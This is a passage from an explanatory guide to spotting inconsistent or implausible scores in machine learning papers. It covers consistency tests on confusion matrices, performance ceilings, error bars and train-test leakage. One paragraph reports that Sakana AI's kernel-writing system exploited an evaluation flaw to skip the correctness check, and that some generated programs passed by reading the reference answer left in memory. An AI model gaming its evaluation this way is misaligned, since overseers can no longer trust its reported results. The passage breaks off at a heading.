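Averaging over classes causes more confusion. When there are several classes, researchers often calculate precision, recall and F1 for each one, treating it as the positive class, and then average the results. These are usually called "macro" averages. Suppose a model sorts 100 photos of cats and 20 of dogs. It labels 20 of the cat photos correctly and labels all the other photos as dogs.

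| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 20/20 = 1.000 | 20/100 = 0.200 | 0.333 |
| Dogs | 20/100 = 0.200 | 20/20 = 1.000 | 0.333 |
| Average | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.333 |

The F1 in the bottom row is far below both precision and recall, but every number is correct. A reviewer who applied the ordinary F1 rule here would wrongly report an error.

Averaged F1 still has an upper limit. Within each class, F1 is at most the arithmetic mean of precision and recall, so averaged F1 is at most the arithmetic mean of averaged precision and averaged recall. An averaged F1 of 0.65 in this table would therefore be impossible. The harmonic mean of the two averages is a tighter limit, and it also applies to averages weighted by class size.

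Some authors do calculate macro F1 as that harmonic mean, which would be 0.600 in the example. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank the same models differently. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) lists several papers that use the harmonic mean version. So if one paper's macro F1 is much higher than another's, it is worth checking whether they used the same formula before comparing their methods.

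### Searching for a confusion matrix

The rules above compare two to four scores at a time. The confusion-matrix test by Fazekas and Kovács checks all the scores together and supports 20 types of score.

The check first turns each printed score into an interval to allow for rounding. Some authors cut off the extra digits or always round up, so Fazekas and Kovács suggest a wide interval, such as 0.4003 to 0.4005 for a printed 0.4004.

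The simplest version of the test then tries every combination of true positives and true negatives, the two counts that are free to vary. For each combination, it calculates the scores and checks whether they all fall inside their intervals. If no combination works, the reported scores are inconsistent with the described test set.

With 1,000 positives and 6,000 negatives, there are about six million combinations of true positives and true negatives. A computer can check that many, but the number grows quickly with the size of the test set. The faster version goes through only the smaller class, here the positives. For each possible number of true positives, it solves each score's formula for the range of true negatives that would fit, then checks whether the ranges share a whole number. This takes 1,001 steps instead of six million, and the work grows only in proportion to the size of the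 test set, so the method is practical even for millions of cases.

Fazekas and Kovács give an example for this test set with an accuracy of 0.6801, an F1 of 0.4004 and a negative predictive value (NPV) of 0.9401. NPV is the share of predicted negatives that are actually negative. They report two solutions, both with 743 true positives, one with 4,031 true negatives and the other with 4,032.

These solutions don't fit the printed accuracy. The model would get 743 + 4,031 = 4,774 or 4,775 of the 7,000 cases right, and both make the accuracy about 0.682. The step for 743 true positives shows the problem:

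| Score | True negatives that fit |
|---|---|
| NPV 0.9401 | 4,026.3 to 4,040.7 |
| F1 0.4004 | 4,030.8 to 4,032.6 |
| Accuracy 0.6801, as printed | 4,017.0 to 4,018.4 |
| Accuracy 0.6821 | 4,031.0 to 4,032.4 |

For this number of true positives, the NPV and F1 ranges overlap at 4,031 and 4,032 true negatives. They don't overlap for any other number of true positives. Neither solution gives the printed accuracy, so the example fails the test it is supposed to pass. The closest candidate, with 748 true positives and 4,012 true negatives, matches the printed accuracy and F1 but gives an NPV of 0.9409.

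An accuracy of 0.6821 passes, and it is almost certainly what Fazekas and Kovács meant. They then say that changing the accuracy "slightly", to 0.6811, makes the scores inconsistent, and 0.6811 differs from 0.6821 by only one digit. The misprint appears in both the 2023 preprint and the 2024 journal article. It doesn't affect the method, but it is a good example of an error that is easier to find by calculation than by reading.

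### Scores averaged over folds

If authors add up the counts from all folds and then calculate each score once, the same search works as for a single test set. More often, they calculate the scores in each fold and average them. Each fold then has its own confusion matrix with two unknown counts, so five folds have ten. Even with about ten positives and ten negatives per fold, there are around 10 billion combinations.

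Fazekas and Kovács instead use integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of conditions. The conditions can only add up the unknowns and multiply them by constants. Sensitivity fits this form because it is the number of true positives divided by a known number of positives. Accuracy, specificity and balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) fit it too. Precision and F1 don't, because the unknown counts also appear in their denominators, so the test leaves them out when they are averages over folds.

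In an example with five folds of about 100 positives and 200 negatives each, the program accepts an accuracy of 0.8290, a sensitivity of 0.7391 and a specificity of 0.8741. If the accuracy is 0.8280 instead, it finds no solution. The test is stricter when it also uses the lowest and highest fold scores, if the paper reports them.

In the same example, the averaged and pooled sensitivities are almost equal, at 0.7391 and 0.7390, but precision is 0.7606 with one method and 0.7465 with the other. It is often unclear from a paper which method was used, and Fazekas and Kovács found no consensus on which is better. They recommend testing both in that case.

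The test also requires the number of positives and negatives in each fold. Stratification determines these numbers. Without it, the program has to check every possible division, and there are 673 for 30 positives and 300 negatives in five folds. The scores are inconsistent only if they fail the test for all 673.

The *mlscorecheck* package (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) has 17 test functions, ten for two-class problems, six for multiclass problems and one for regression. It also includes ready-made settings for ten public medical datasets, so a reviewer doesn't have to count the cases. In 2023 it didn't support repeated random splits into training and test sets, which are common in medicine.

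### A hundred papers on retinal vessels

The largest application so far is the retinal study, which came before the general method. Researchers have written hundreds of programs that mark the blood vessels in photographs of the retina, and many use a public dataset called DRIVE. It has 20 training and 20 test images, and a person has marked every vessel pixel. Since everyone uses the same test images, the scores should be directly comparable.

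The photographs show a disc, or field of view, that covers 69% of the image on a black background. Some authors evaluate their programs only on the disc, and others use all pixels, including the black corners, where there are obviously no vessels. Kovács and Fazekas measured the difference this makes by comparing a second person's markings with the first person's. The accuracy was 0.9473 inside the disc and 0.9636 on all pixels, a much larger difference than the improvements of 0.001 that authors in this field often claim.

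Few papers state which pixels they used, but the scores can show which. One test image has 29,412 vessel pixels and 194,965 others inside the disc. Including the corners raises the second number to 300,520 and hardly changes the first. On this image, the second person's sensitivity was 0.7965 and specificity was 0.9722. These scores imply an accuracy of 0.9492 inside the disc and 0.9565 on all pixels. The actual accuracy was 0.9492, so the scores are consistent only with using the pixels inside the disc.

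Kovács and Fazekas applied this kind of test to 100 papers.

| Scores fit | Papers |
|---|---|
| Field of view only | 36 |
| All pixels | 28 |
| Neither | 36 |

Their 2024 article puts the last group at about 30%. Of the 29 papers that stated which pixels they used, only 15 had scores that matched the statement. Of the 100 papers, 91 ranked methods using scores computed on different pixels.

When Kovács and Fazekas converted all the scores to the field of view and left out the papers that fit neither, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with the old one. The best accuracy fell from 0.9898 to 0.9582, which is about one percentage point better than the second person's. The published scores suggested that programs had overtaken that person by 2007, but the adjusted scores suggest they only drew level in 2014.

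The 36 papers do not necessarily have false numbers. Some authors seem to have drawn their own version of the disc. Several papers report the second person's accuracy as 0.9464 or 0.9470 instead of 0.9473, which a slightly different outline would explain. The classification was also a majority vote, so a paper that gave scores for two images went into the "neither" group if only one fitted. This happened at least twice, and a single misprint could have caused it.

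There is also reason to think that the count of 36 is too low, because the test is much weaker for papers that printed only averages over the 20 images than for those that printed scores for individual images. Of the 36 papers that printed individual scores, 20 fitted neither option, compared with 16 of the 64 that printed only averages. When Kovács and Fazekas retested those 20 using only their averages, 15 passed. So some of the papers that printed only averages would probably have failed if they had printed individual scores.

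### Skin lesions

Fazekas and Kovács did a smaller study of programs that classify photographs of skin lesions, for example as melanoma or harmless. They took the ten most cited papers from a survey of the field. Three were unsuitable because they gave too few details or covered a different task. The other seven contained 139 sets of scores, and 30 of these were inconsistent.

Two papers had 24 of the inconsistencies between them. Three others had between one and three each, out of 18 to 32 sets, and these are probably misprints. The remaining two papers had none.

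In one of those two, all 20 sets failed. Fazekas and Kovács looked for an innocent explanation. Accuracy was sometimes above both sensitivity and specificity, so they tried swapping accuracy and specificity. They also tried leaving out one of the harmless lesion types. Nothing they tried made the scores consistent, and they concluded that the scores are not comparable with those of other papers on the same dataset. The paper they tested had 312 citations at the time.

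In the other paper, four of eight sets failed, for a reason given in its text. The authors had calculated each score twice, once with each class as the positive one, and averaged the two results, weighted by class size. Averaging sensitivity this way gives accuracy, because the class sizes cancel out and leave the number of correct answers divided by the number of cases. Averaging specificity this way gives a number with no common interpretation. The arithmetic was right, but Fazekas and Kovács still count these scores as inconsistent because they don't match the usual definitions. That label is useful to anyone comparing the paper with others, although the problem is different from a wrong number.

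### What "no false alarms" means

Fazekas and Kovács say that their test can't produce false positives, and mlscorecheck's *Introduction* gives its specificity as 1.0. The claim is true in the narrow sense that no experiment of the assumed kind could have produced scores that fail the test. Fazekas and Kovács contrast their test with an older program, DConfusion, which ignored rounding and averaging and could therefore reject correct scores.

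However, a reviewer who uses the test to look for authors' mistakes can get false alarms. The test compares the scores with the experiment that the reviewer assumes, and the assumption may be wrong. For example, if a reviewer tests the two-fold X-ray averages as scores from a single test set, the program reports an inconsistency even though every number is right. The same would happen if the authors had dropped some unreadable images, used class-weighted scores as in the skin lesion paper, or drawn a different outline around the retina. Fazekas and Kovács acknowledge that the assumed setup may be at fault, but they don't count that as a false alarm.

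Users can also misread the output. In mlscorecheck, "inconsistency: False" means that the scores passed. The package's *Retina image processing* gives an example where the scores pass for the field of view and fail for all pixels, but the explanation below it says that no evaluation method could have produced them. The retinal study lists the same three scores for an earlier paper that Kovács co-wrote, and found them consistent with the field of view.

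A sensible precaution is to test several plausible setups, as the retinal package does by trying both choices of pixels and both ways of averaging. But each extra setup makes it more likely that wrong scores will fit one by accident. A result that fails under every reasonable setup is therefore strong evidence of a problem, while a fit under one unusual setup shows only that the scores could be correct.

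How often the test misses real problems depends on the type of problem and on how many scores and decimals a paper reports. In simulations by Fazekas and Kovács, the test had at least a 71% chance of detecting an inconsistency when scores were given to four decimals, and a lower chance with fewer decimals. The 71% comes from a dataset of 300 recordings from pregnant women, 38 of whom gave birth early. The simulated mistake was adding synthetic positive cases before dividing the data into folds, the same mistake found in a group of papers on predicting preterm birth. The simulation chose the number of correct answers at random, but the suspicious papers reported nearly perfect scores, so the chance of detection could be different for those papers.

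For skin lesions, the simulated mistake was a misprint that changed the last digit of the accuracy by one. When scores were given to at least three decimals, the test caught nearly all of these misprints. The scores came from a single test set of known size, which allows far fewer possible values than averages over folds. The melanoma dataset from 2016, for example, has 379 test images, 75 of them melanomas. An accuracy of 0.7916 means 300 correct answers, and the next possible value is 0.7942, so the accuracy alone is enough to rule out almost any misprint in between. The same test would do much worse on a set of 100,000 images with scores printed to two decimals, because many confusion matrices would fit.

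## When is a score or an improvement too good to be true?

A table can pass every arithmetic check and still report an impossibly high accuracy or a gain far larger than any before it. To judge such a figure, a reviewer needs a rough idea of the best possible score on the task, the scores of earlier methods, and how much scores vary by chance.

### Wrong labels and wrong graders

The ceiling is the best score that the labels, the data or the hardware allow. It is often below 100% because some labels in the test set are wrong. Suppose 15 of the 300 test X-rays have the wrong label. A model that diagnosed every patient correctly would match only 285 labels and score 95%. A model that scored 98% would match 294, so at least nine of those matches would be wrong diagnoses. That can happen if the training labels contain the same systematic mistakes, or if the model had access to the test labels.

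Researchers usually estimate the share of wrong labels by having experts recheck them. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* for six sets of physics questions on which leading language models seemed to do badly. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the theory of condensed matter, physicists repaired 29 questions or reference answers and dropped one. With the same grader, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% on the original questions to 87.2% on the corrected ones. So before doubting a score of 87% on this benchmark, a reviewer should check which version the authors used.

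Flawed questions don't set a hard limit on a model's score. Only 20 of the 50 questions (40%) needed no change, yet the model had scored 61% before the repairs. An ambiguous question still has a reference answer, and a model can match it by guessing what the question's author meant.

The audit's result for the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, another set of hard questions, is weaker evidence. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The model had about 95 correct answers before and 91 after, so nearly all of the rise comes from dropping questions. The auditors also looked only at questions that the model had missed in every attempt, and didn't check whether any of its other answers had been marked correct because they matched a wrong reference answer.

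A faulty grader also lowers the highest achievable score. The automatic grader of PHYBench, another of the six sets, gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal to it.

Correcting the labels can also raise some methods' scores more than others'. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests how well programs decide which meaning a word has in a sentence, and scores the same predictions against successive versions of the labels. The last round of corrections added 1.7 to 3.8 points to the scores of language models, but 0.3 to 0.7 points to those of systems trained specifically for the task. Two papers could therefore correctly report scores a few points apart for the same model if they used different versions of the labels.

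### Disagreement and chance

Some cases have no certain answer. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, and two radiologists may read the same image differently. The best a model can do is to pick the likelier answer every time. The error rate that remains is called the Bayes error, and for yes/no questions it is

Bayes error = average of min(p, 1 − p),

where p is the probability that a case is positive, given everything the model can see. Suppose 240 of the 300 X-rays are clear-cut and the other 60 each have a 70% chance of one answer and a 30% chance of the other. The best possible model would get about 60 × 0.3 = 18 wrong, so the Bayes error is 6% and the ceiling is 94%.

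The true probabilities are rarely known, as *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) points out. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates them by asking many people to label each case. If 35 of 50 people see a cat, the probability of the label "cat" is about 0.7.

The estimate is poor with only a few annotators. If 70% of people would say yes to an image and 30% no, three annotators will all agree 37% of the time, and the image will seem unambiguous. The rest of the time they will split two to one. On average the formula gives an error of 21% instead of 30%, which makes the ceiling look nine points higher than it is.

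Statistical corrections for this exist, but they disagree. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, compared several on GoEmotions, a set of short texts with about 3.4 annotators each. With seven emotion classes, the estimated lowest possible error ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the method. For one widely used classifier, the estimated share of its errors that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%. A share of 103% would mean that the classifier made fewer errors than the lowest possible number. Inoshita concluded only that at least about a third of its errors are unavoidable.

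A model can score above the rate at which two annotators agree with each other, although many researchers have used that rate as a simpler ceiling. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that it approximates the upper limit for a classifier. Suppose two annotators each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the questions, but a perfect model would agree with either of them on 90%, which is eight points higher.

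A ceiling also depends on what information the model has. Ishida and colleagues estimated that the lowest possible error in predicting the ICLR conference's decisions from its reviewers' scores was between 6.8% and 9.6%, depending on the year, so a claim of 98% accuracy from the scores alone would deserve a close look. A program that also read the reviewers' discussion might do better. The estimate also assumes that the scores translate into correct probabilities, and adjusting them to fit the overall acceptance rate doesn't guarantee that. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) shows why with an extreme example. If half of all cases are positive, predicting a 50% chance for every case is right on average, but the formula then gives an error of 50% even if positive and negative cases are easy to tell apart.

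### Noise in measurements

In chemistry and biology the labels are often laboratory measurements, and repeating a measurement gives a slightly different value. A model that knew the true value would still miss the measured one. For predicted quantities, *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise* (2019) gives the approximate limit

highest R² = 1 − (variance of the noise / variance of the measured values).

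If the measured values have an SD of 1.0 and the noise has an SD of 0.5, the highest possible R² is 1 − 0.5²/1.0² = 0.75. This formula assumes that both the values and the noise are normally distributed. The lowest possible RMSE is the SD of the noise, and the lowest possible MAE is about 0.8 times that if the noise is normally distributed.

Crusius, Cipcigan and Biggin (2024), in *Are we fitting data or noise?*, estimated performance ceilings for nine datasets by simulation. They took the measured values, added random noise as large as the experimental error, and scored the noisy values as if a model had predicted them. The average score over 1,000 repetitions is the maximum bound. Their "realistic" bound adds noise to both the simulated predictions and the values they are scored against, which in effect assumes that the model's own errors are as large as the measurement errors. Seven of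 the nine datasets are listed here.

| Dataset | Score | Maximum bound | Realistic bound | Best reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caco-2 (passage through intestinal cells) | MAE, lower is better | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| BACE (blocking an enzyme, yes/no) | AUC | 0.84 | not defined | 0.86 |
| Rzepiela (passage through an artificial membrane) | R² | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig (reaction yields) | R² | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
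| AqSolDB (solubility) | MAE | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Lipophilicity | MAE | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Band gaps of materials | MAE | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The first three models beat the maximum bound and the fourth beats the realistic one. The other three still have room to improve.

Calculating the ceiling requires a good estimate of the noise, and repeated measurements are the best evidence for it. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction* (2026) found that different laboratories' measurements of the same PROTAC, a drug that makes a cell destroy a particular protein, typically differed 3.7-fold.

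If two repeats of a measurement correlate at r, a perfect model's predictions can correlate with a single measurement at up to √r, because both repeats contain noise and the model adds none. Some researchers use r as the ceiling, which is too strict. *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction* (2026) puts the ceiling for predicting which cancer cells respond to a new drug at about 0.754, the estimated agreement between repeats. If that is an ordinary correlation between single measurements, a perfect model could reach about 0.87, so a reported 0.80 would be surprising but not impossible.

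### Limits on speed

Claims about speed have firmer limits, because a chip's specifications give the most operations it can do per second. Stanford's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a set of tasks for AI systems that write fast programs for graphics chips, works through an example. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices the standard way takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most 990 trillion per second at the precision used, so the calculation takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the matrices in and out of memory takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but the chip can do that at the same time, so the larger figure is the limit. If a program seems faster than that, and it doesn't use a method that needs fewer operations, something is wrong with the program or the timing.

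The same reasoning limits speed-ups. If the existing program runs at a fifth of the chip's top speed, no program that does the same operations can run more than five times as fast on that chip.

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced that its AI system had written programs 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of them and found that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the check for correct answers. Sakana apologised and confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

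Stanford lists similar tricks. Some generated programs did nothing, and passed because the checker read the correct answer the reference program had left in memory. In other cases the timer didn't cover the whole calculation.

### How a score gets past its ceiling

Inoshita treats a score clearly above the ceiling as a warning sign with three possible causes: the ceiling is wrong, test labels leaked, or the ceiling and the score use different evaluation rules. A small excess could also be due to chance.

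Ishida and colleagues got results that looked too good to be true on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs. About 50 people had relabelled each test image, which gave a good estimate of the lowest possible error on questions such as "animal or object?". A Vision Transformer model had a lower error than this estimate in all four versions of the task that they tried. They first suspected that the model had adapted too closely to the test set, which contains copies of training images. They replaced the copies, and then tried a new test set. The model's error went up, but it was still below the estimated minimum.

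The explanation was in how the images were labelled. The creators of CIFAR-10 had searched the web for terms such as "cat", shrunk the pictures and had people remove mistakes. The 50 relabellers saw only the small, blurred versions and had to choose among ten classes, so their labels were less certain than the originals. When Ishida and colleagues scored the model against labels drawn from the relabellers' answers, its error was level with the minimum or slightly above it.

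Experts typically agree 82–88% of the time on whether an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, is normal. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports models whose accuracy exceeds this agreement rate on a dataset labeled entirely by one team. A model can learn that team's labeling habits, including the debatable ones, and so match its labels more closely than any other expert would.

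The chemistry results are harder to explain. Crusius and colleagues suggest that the models may be fitting noise, but a model can't learn the random error in a measurement it has never seen. Random splits put similar compounds in both the training and test sets, which explains a score near the ceiling better than one above it. A near-copy in the training set helps the model predict the compound's value but not the error in the test measurement. A model can beat a correct ceiling by more than luck only if it had access to the test measurements, if related measurements in the training and test sets share an error, or if researchers chose among models by their test scores.

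The small excesses for BACE (0.86 against 0.84) and Rzepiela (0.81 against 0.80) may be luck. *VEFill*, a model that predicts the effects of protein mutations, also slightly exceeds the estimated ceiling for a few of 139 protein domains, which its developers say is expected from sampling variability. The Caco-2 result is more serious. Even a perfect model could reach an MAE of 0.27 only if the measurement noise were at most 0.34 log units, and a model with errors as large as the noise could reach it only if the noise were about 0.24. Crusius and colleagues assumed 0.42, based on a comparison of ten compounds in seven laboratories. The noise in this dataset may be lower, so it would make sense to check that estimate and how the model was chosen.

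The ceiling limits the reported score, not how good the model really is. *Characterizing Uncertainty in Machine Learning for Chemistry* points out that noise in the test set can make a model look worse than it is. A score may therefore exceed an old ceiling only because the new test set is cleaner.

### Earlier results and weak baselines

The ceiling on a score is often unknown or too high to rule out much. *AssayBench* (2026), a test of whether AI can predict the results of gene experiments, found that using one repeat of an experiment to predict another scored nearly twice as high as the best language model, so a model could improve a lot on this test without coming near the limit.

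Readers can also compare a new score with the spread of earlier results on the same test. If seven methods over four years raised the score from 81% to 84% in steps of half a point, a claim of 91% is a jump of 14 such steps. It may be right, but the paper should explain where the gain came from. The comparison fails if the earlier papers used different test cases or scoring rules, as Kovács and Fazekas found for retinal vessel segmentation.

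An improvement can also come from a poorly tuned baseline. Most methods have settings that authors must choose, such as the learning rate, and this choice can affect the score more than the method does. Suppose a group tries 50 combinations of settings for its own method but runs the baseline once with its defaults. It reports 84.0% against 79.5%, a gain of 4.5 points. If the baseline's own paper reports 83.6% on the same test, the real gain is at most 0.4 points. The group's reported numbers are all correct, so the best way to catch the problem is to look up the baseline's score elsewhere. It also helps to look for a statement that both methods got the same number of trials.

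A baseline can also be too simple. In the cancer drug study, a model has to rank cells by how sensitive they are to a drug that wasn't in its training data. A predictor that gives every cell the drug's average scores 0 by definition, because it can't rank cells. Ranking cells by their average sensitivity to other drugs already scores 0.645. A complicated model that scored 0.65 would look impressive if it were compared only with the drug average, even though it barely improves on the cell average. The best method in the study scored 0.701, and it needed 50 trial measurements of the new drug.

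An audit of 51 datasets for AI drug discovery found that conflicting labels and leakage can also change which algorithms seem to work best, according to Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards*.

### How likely is a surprising gain to be real?

Twyman's law, named after the British media researcher Tony Twyman, is the rule of thumb that "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong." It follows from how often real gains and errors occur.

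Suppose researchers run 1,000 experiments on a well-studied task. In 10 of them, the new method really improves the score by ten points. In another 40, the method is no better, but leakage, a bug or a weak baseline produces the same gain. The other 950 show no such gain. Only 10 of the 50 ten-point gains are real, so the chance that any one of them is real is one in five.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a reported improvement is real depend on how often real improvements of that size occur relative to how often errors produce them. These odds usually fall as the improvement gets larger. Real half-point improvements are common, so a reported one may well be real. Real twenty-point improvements are rare, but a leaked answer can produce one as easily as it can produce a small one.

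The same calculation applies to ordinary statistical tests. A result significant at the 5% level can have much more than a 5% chance of being a fluke. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) lists the belief that the chance is only 5% among common misunderstandings about online experiments, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different users. Suppose 10 of every 100 ideas really work and the test detects 80% of those, or 8. Of the 90 that don't work, 2.5%, or 2.25 on average, will look significantly better by chance. So 2.25 of the 10.25 apparent successes, or 22%, are flukes.

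Real advances also look implausible at first. AI scores now rise by large amounts within months, so a reader who relies on the pace of two years ago will reject many true results. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions, the corrected scores in Ansari and colleagues' audit were 87.5% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 54.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is a difference of 33 points between two leading models on the same questions with the same grader, though Gemini ran at a lower reasoning setting, which may account for some of it. Twyman's law also applies to surprisingly bad results. The low scores from before the correction turned out to be misleading, and Ansari and colleagues started their audit partly because poor physics scores seemed odd for models that had helped to settle long-standing mathematical conjectures.

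The objection is a good reason to choose the 1% carefully. If 10% of the experiments produced a real ten-point gain and 4% produced an error, a reported gain would be real 10 times out of 14 (71%). The prior should come from recent claims of the same kind. For a new general-purpose model, that means the gains between successive models over the past few months. For a new classifier on a ten-year-old medical dataset with a few hundred patients, it means earlier papers on that dataset and similar ones. The count is unusually clear for civil war prediction, where all four papers in Kapoor and Narayanan's sample that claimed a large advantage for complex models had leakage. That is strong evidence about the next such paper in political science but very weak evidence about a new language model.

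The error rate is higher when the authors split related cases at random between the training and test sets or used the test set to choose a model, and lower when outsiders can run the model themselves. The error rate and the rate of real gains are both guesses, so it is better to try a range of values. If a claim is probably real at one end of the range and probably false at the other, the reviewer should look for more evidence instead of arguing about the prior. In the example with 10 real gains and 40 errors, a rerun that exposes three quarters of the errors leaves 10 of each, which raises the chance that the gain is real from 20% to 50%.

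No prior can rescue a score above a correct ceiling, however fast the field is moving.

### Differences and error bars

A gain can also be so small that chance explains it. The standard error due to the choice of test items was 1.7 percentage points for the X-ray model's 300 images. For an accuracy of 90% on 500 items, it is √(0.9 × 0.1/500) = 0.0134, or about 1.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 87.4% to 92.6%. Halving the standard error would require four times as many items.

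A difference below 1.3 points can still be meaningful. Two models tested on the same 500 items face the same easy and hard questions, so only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong matter. Suppose one model gets 450 right and the other 455. If they disagree in this way on 25 items, the higher-scoring model got 15 of them right and the other got 10, and 25 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 42% of the time. If they disagree on only five items, the higher-scoring model got all five right, and five flips would split that unevenly only 6% of the time. Papers rarely print the number of disagreements, but authors who kept their models' predictions can easily supply it.

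Error bars can be too small to be possible. Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 0.900 ± 0.002 from cross-validation with ten folds of 50 items, where 0.002 is the SD over the folds. Each fold's accuracy is a multiple of 1/50, or 0.02. If all ten folds have the same accuracy, the SD is zero. The smallest nonzero SD occurs when one fold has one more or one fewer correct answer than the others, and it is 0.02 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.006. (Dividing by nine instead of ten also gives 0.006 after rounding.) The reported SD of 0.002 therefore can't be right.

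At an accuracy of 0.9, chance alone should make the accuracies of 50-item folds vary with an SD of about √(0.9 × 0.1/50) = 0.042. An SD below 0.01 should almost never happen, so even 0.006 would be very surprising.

The 0.002 could innocently be a standard error, since an SD of 0.0063 across ten folds gives 0.0063/√10 = 0.002, although the fold scores would still have to be suspiciously alike. More plausibly, it is the SD of the overall averages from several repeats of the cross-validation with different splits. Each average covers all 500 items and moves in steps of 0.002, so a small SD would be quite normal.

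A small spread is also legitimate across random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the model's starting values and the order of the examples. If researchers train a model with five seeds and test each version on the same 500 items, all five may get 449, 450 or 451 right, because the same items are easy for all of them. An SD of 0.002 (0.2 points) is then unremarkable. But it measures only the variation from training, not the SD of 1.3 points that comes from the choice of test items, so it can't show that the model would score 90% on 500 new items.

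Sampling error is worst when one class is rare. Blair and Sambanis tested their model of civil war onset on data with only 11 outbreaks and reported an AUC of 0.85, better than the baselines in the same paper. Kapoor and Narayanan repeatedly resampled the test data and got a 95% interval for the AUC of 0.66 to 0.95. They found that the model had no significant advantage over any of four baselines, with one-tailed p-values between 0.14 and 0.34.

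The interval is so wide because AUC is an average over the positive cases, which here are 11 outbreaks. Each outbreak contributes the share of peaceful cases that the model ranked below it. If a single outbreak had moved from the top of the ranking to the middle, the AUC would have dropped by 0.5/11, or about 0.045. A large total number of cases doesn't narrow the interval when nearly all of them are peaceful. Nine of the 12 civil war papers with complete code and data compared models without a significance test or measure of uncertainty.

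### The best of many runs

Trying many versions and reporting the best one raises the score even if all the versions are equally good, because the best score is partly due to luck. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the expected increase depends on the number of versions and the standard deviation of their scores.

| Versions tried | Bonus if the SD is 0.5 points | Bonus if the SD is 1.3 points |
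|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

The middle column is a reasonable guess for one method run with different seeds on a fixed test set. The last column fits models that make unrelated mistakes on 500 items. Real cases usually fall between the two. Most of the bonus comes from the first ten or twenty tries.

Trying many versions of a method is normal and harmless if researchers choose among them on a separate validation set and then run only the chosen one on the test set. A reviewer can check whether the paper describes this step. If it doesn't, and the reported gain is about what picking the best of a plausible number of tries would produce by chance, selection could explain all of it. Comparing the best of 20 runs of a new method with a single run of the baseline is especially unfair.

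A language model's score can also be inflated by counting only its best attempt at each question. Ansari and colleagues report both the average accuracy over four attempts (mean@4) and the share of questions the model solved at least once in four attempts (pass@4). On the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol had a mean@4 of 78.7% and a pass@4 of 91.4%. Both figures are correct, but pass@4 is the score the model would get if someone who knew the answers picked its best attempt at each question. A paper that compared its own model's pass@4 with a rival's mean@4 could report a gain of nearly 13 points even if the two models were identical.

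## How does train-test leakage arise, and what traces does it leave?

Choosing the best of 50 runs by test score is a form of leakage, because the choice of which model to report then depends on the test answers. Other forms happen earlier, when researchers collect the data, prepare it or train the model. Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types under three headings.

### No clean separation of training and test data

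Some researchers use no test set and score the model on its training data. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list from Princeton University, includes a 2001 review of research on family relations in which all 15 papers had this problem. The trace is a reported accuracy with no mention of a train-test split or cross-validation.

Another mistake is to prepare the training and test data together. Preparation can include rescaling the numbers, filling in missing values, and oversampling, which means adding copies or synthetic examples of a rare class to balance the data. Suppose a group has 300 X-rays, 100 of them with pneumonia, and adds one copy of each pneumonia image. If it then sets aside a random 100 of the 400 images for testing, about three quarters of the pneumonia images in the test set will have a duplicate in the training set. A reader may notice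 that the paper reports 400 images from a dataset of 300, or that about half the test cases are positive when only a third of the original images were.

Feature selection can leak answers too. A feature is one piece of information that the model uses, such as a patient's age, and researchers with thousands of features often keep only those most closely related to the answer. If they use all the data to choose, the test answers influence the choice. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with random numbers in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*. They generated 200 cases with 10,000 random features and random yes/no labels, then kept the 25 features that best matched the labels before splitting the data. The model should have scored about 50%, but it scored 76%. With so many features, the best 25 will correlate with the labels at about 0.2 or more by chance, and the correlations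 extend to the test cases because those cases were used in the selection. The warning signs are far more features than cases, and a methods section that describes the selection before the split.

Duplicates are the remaining type under this heading. If a record occurs twice in a dataset, one copy can land in the training set and the other in the test set, as happened with some CIFAR-10 photographs described in the previous section. The paper usually shows no sign of this, though the risk is higher if the dataset combines several public collections that may share a source.

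### Illegitimate features

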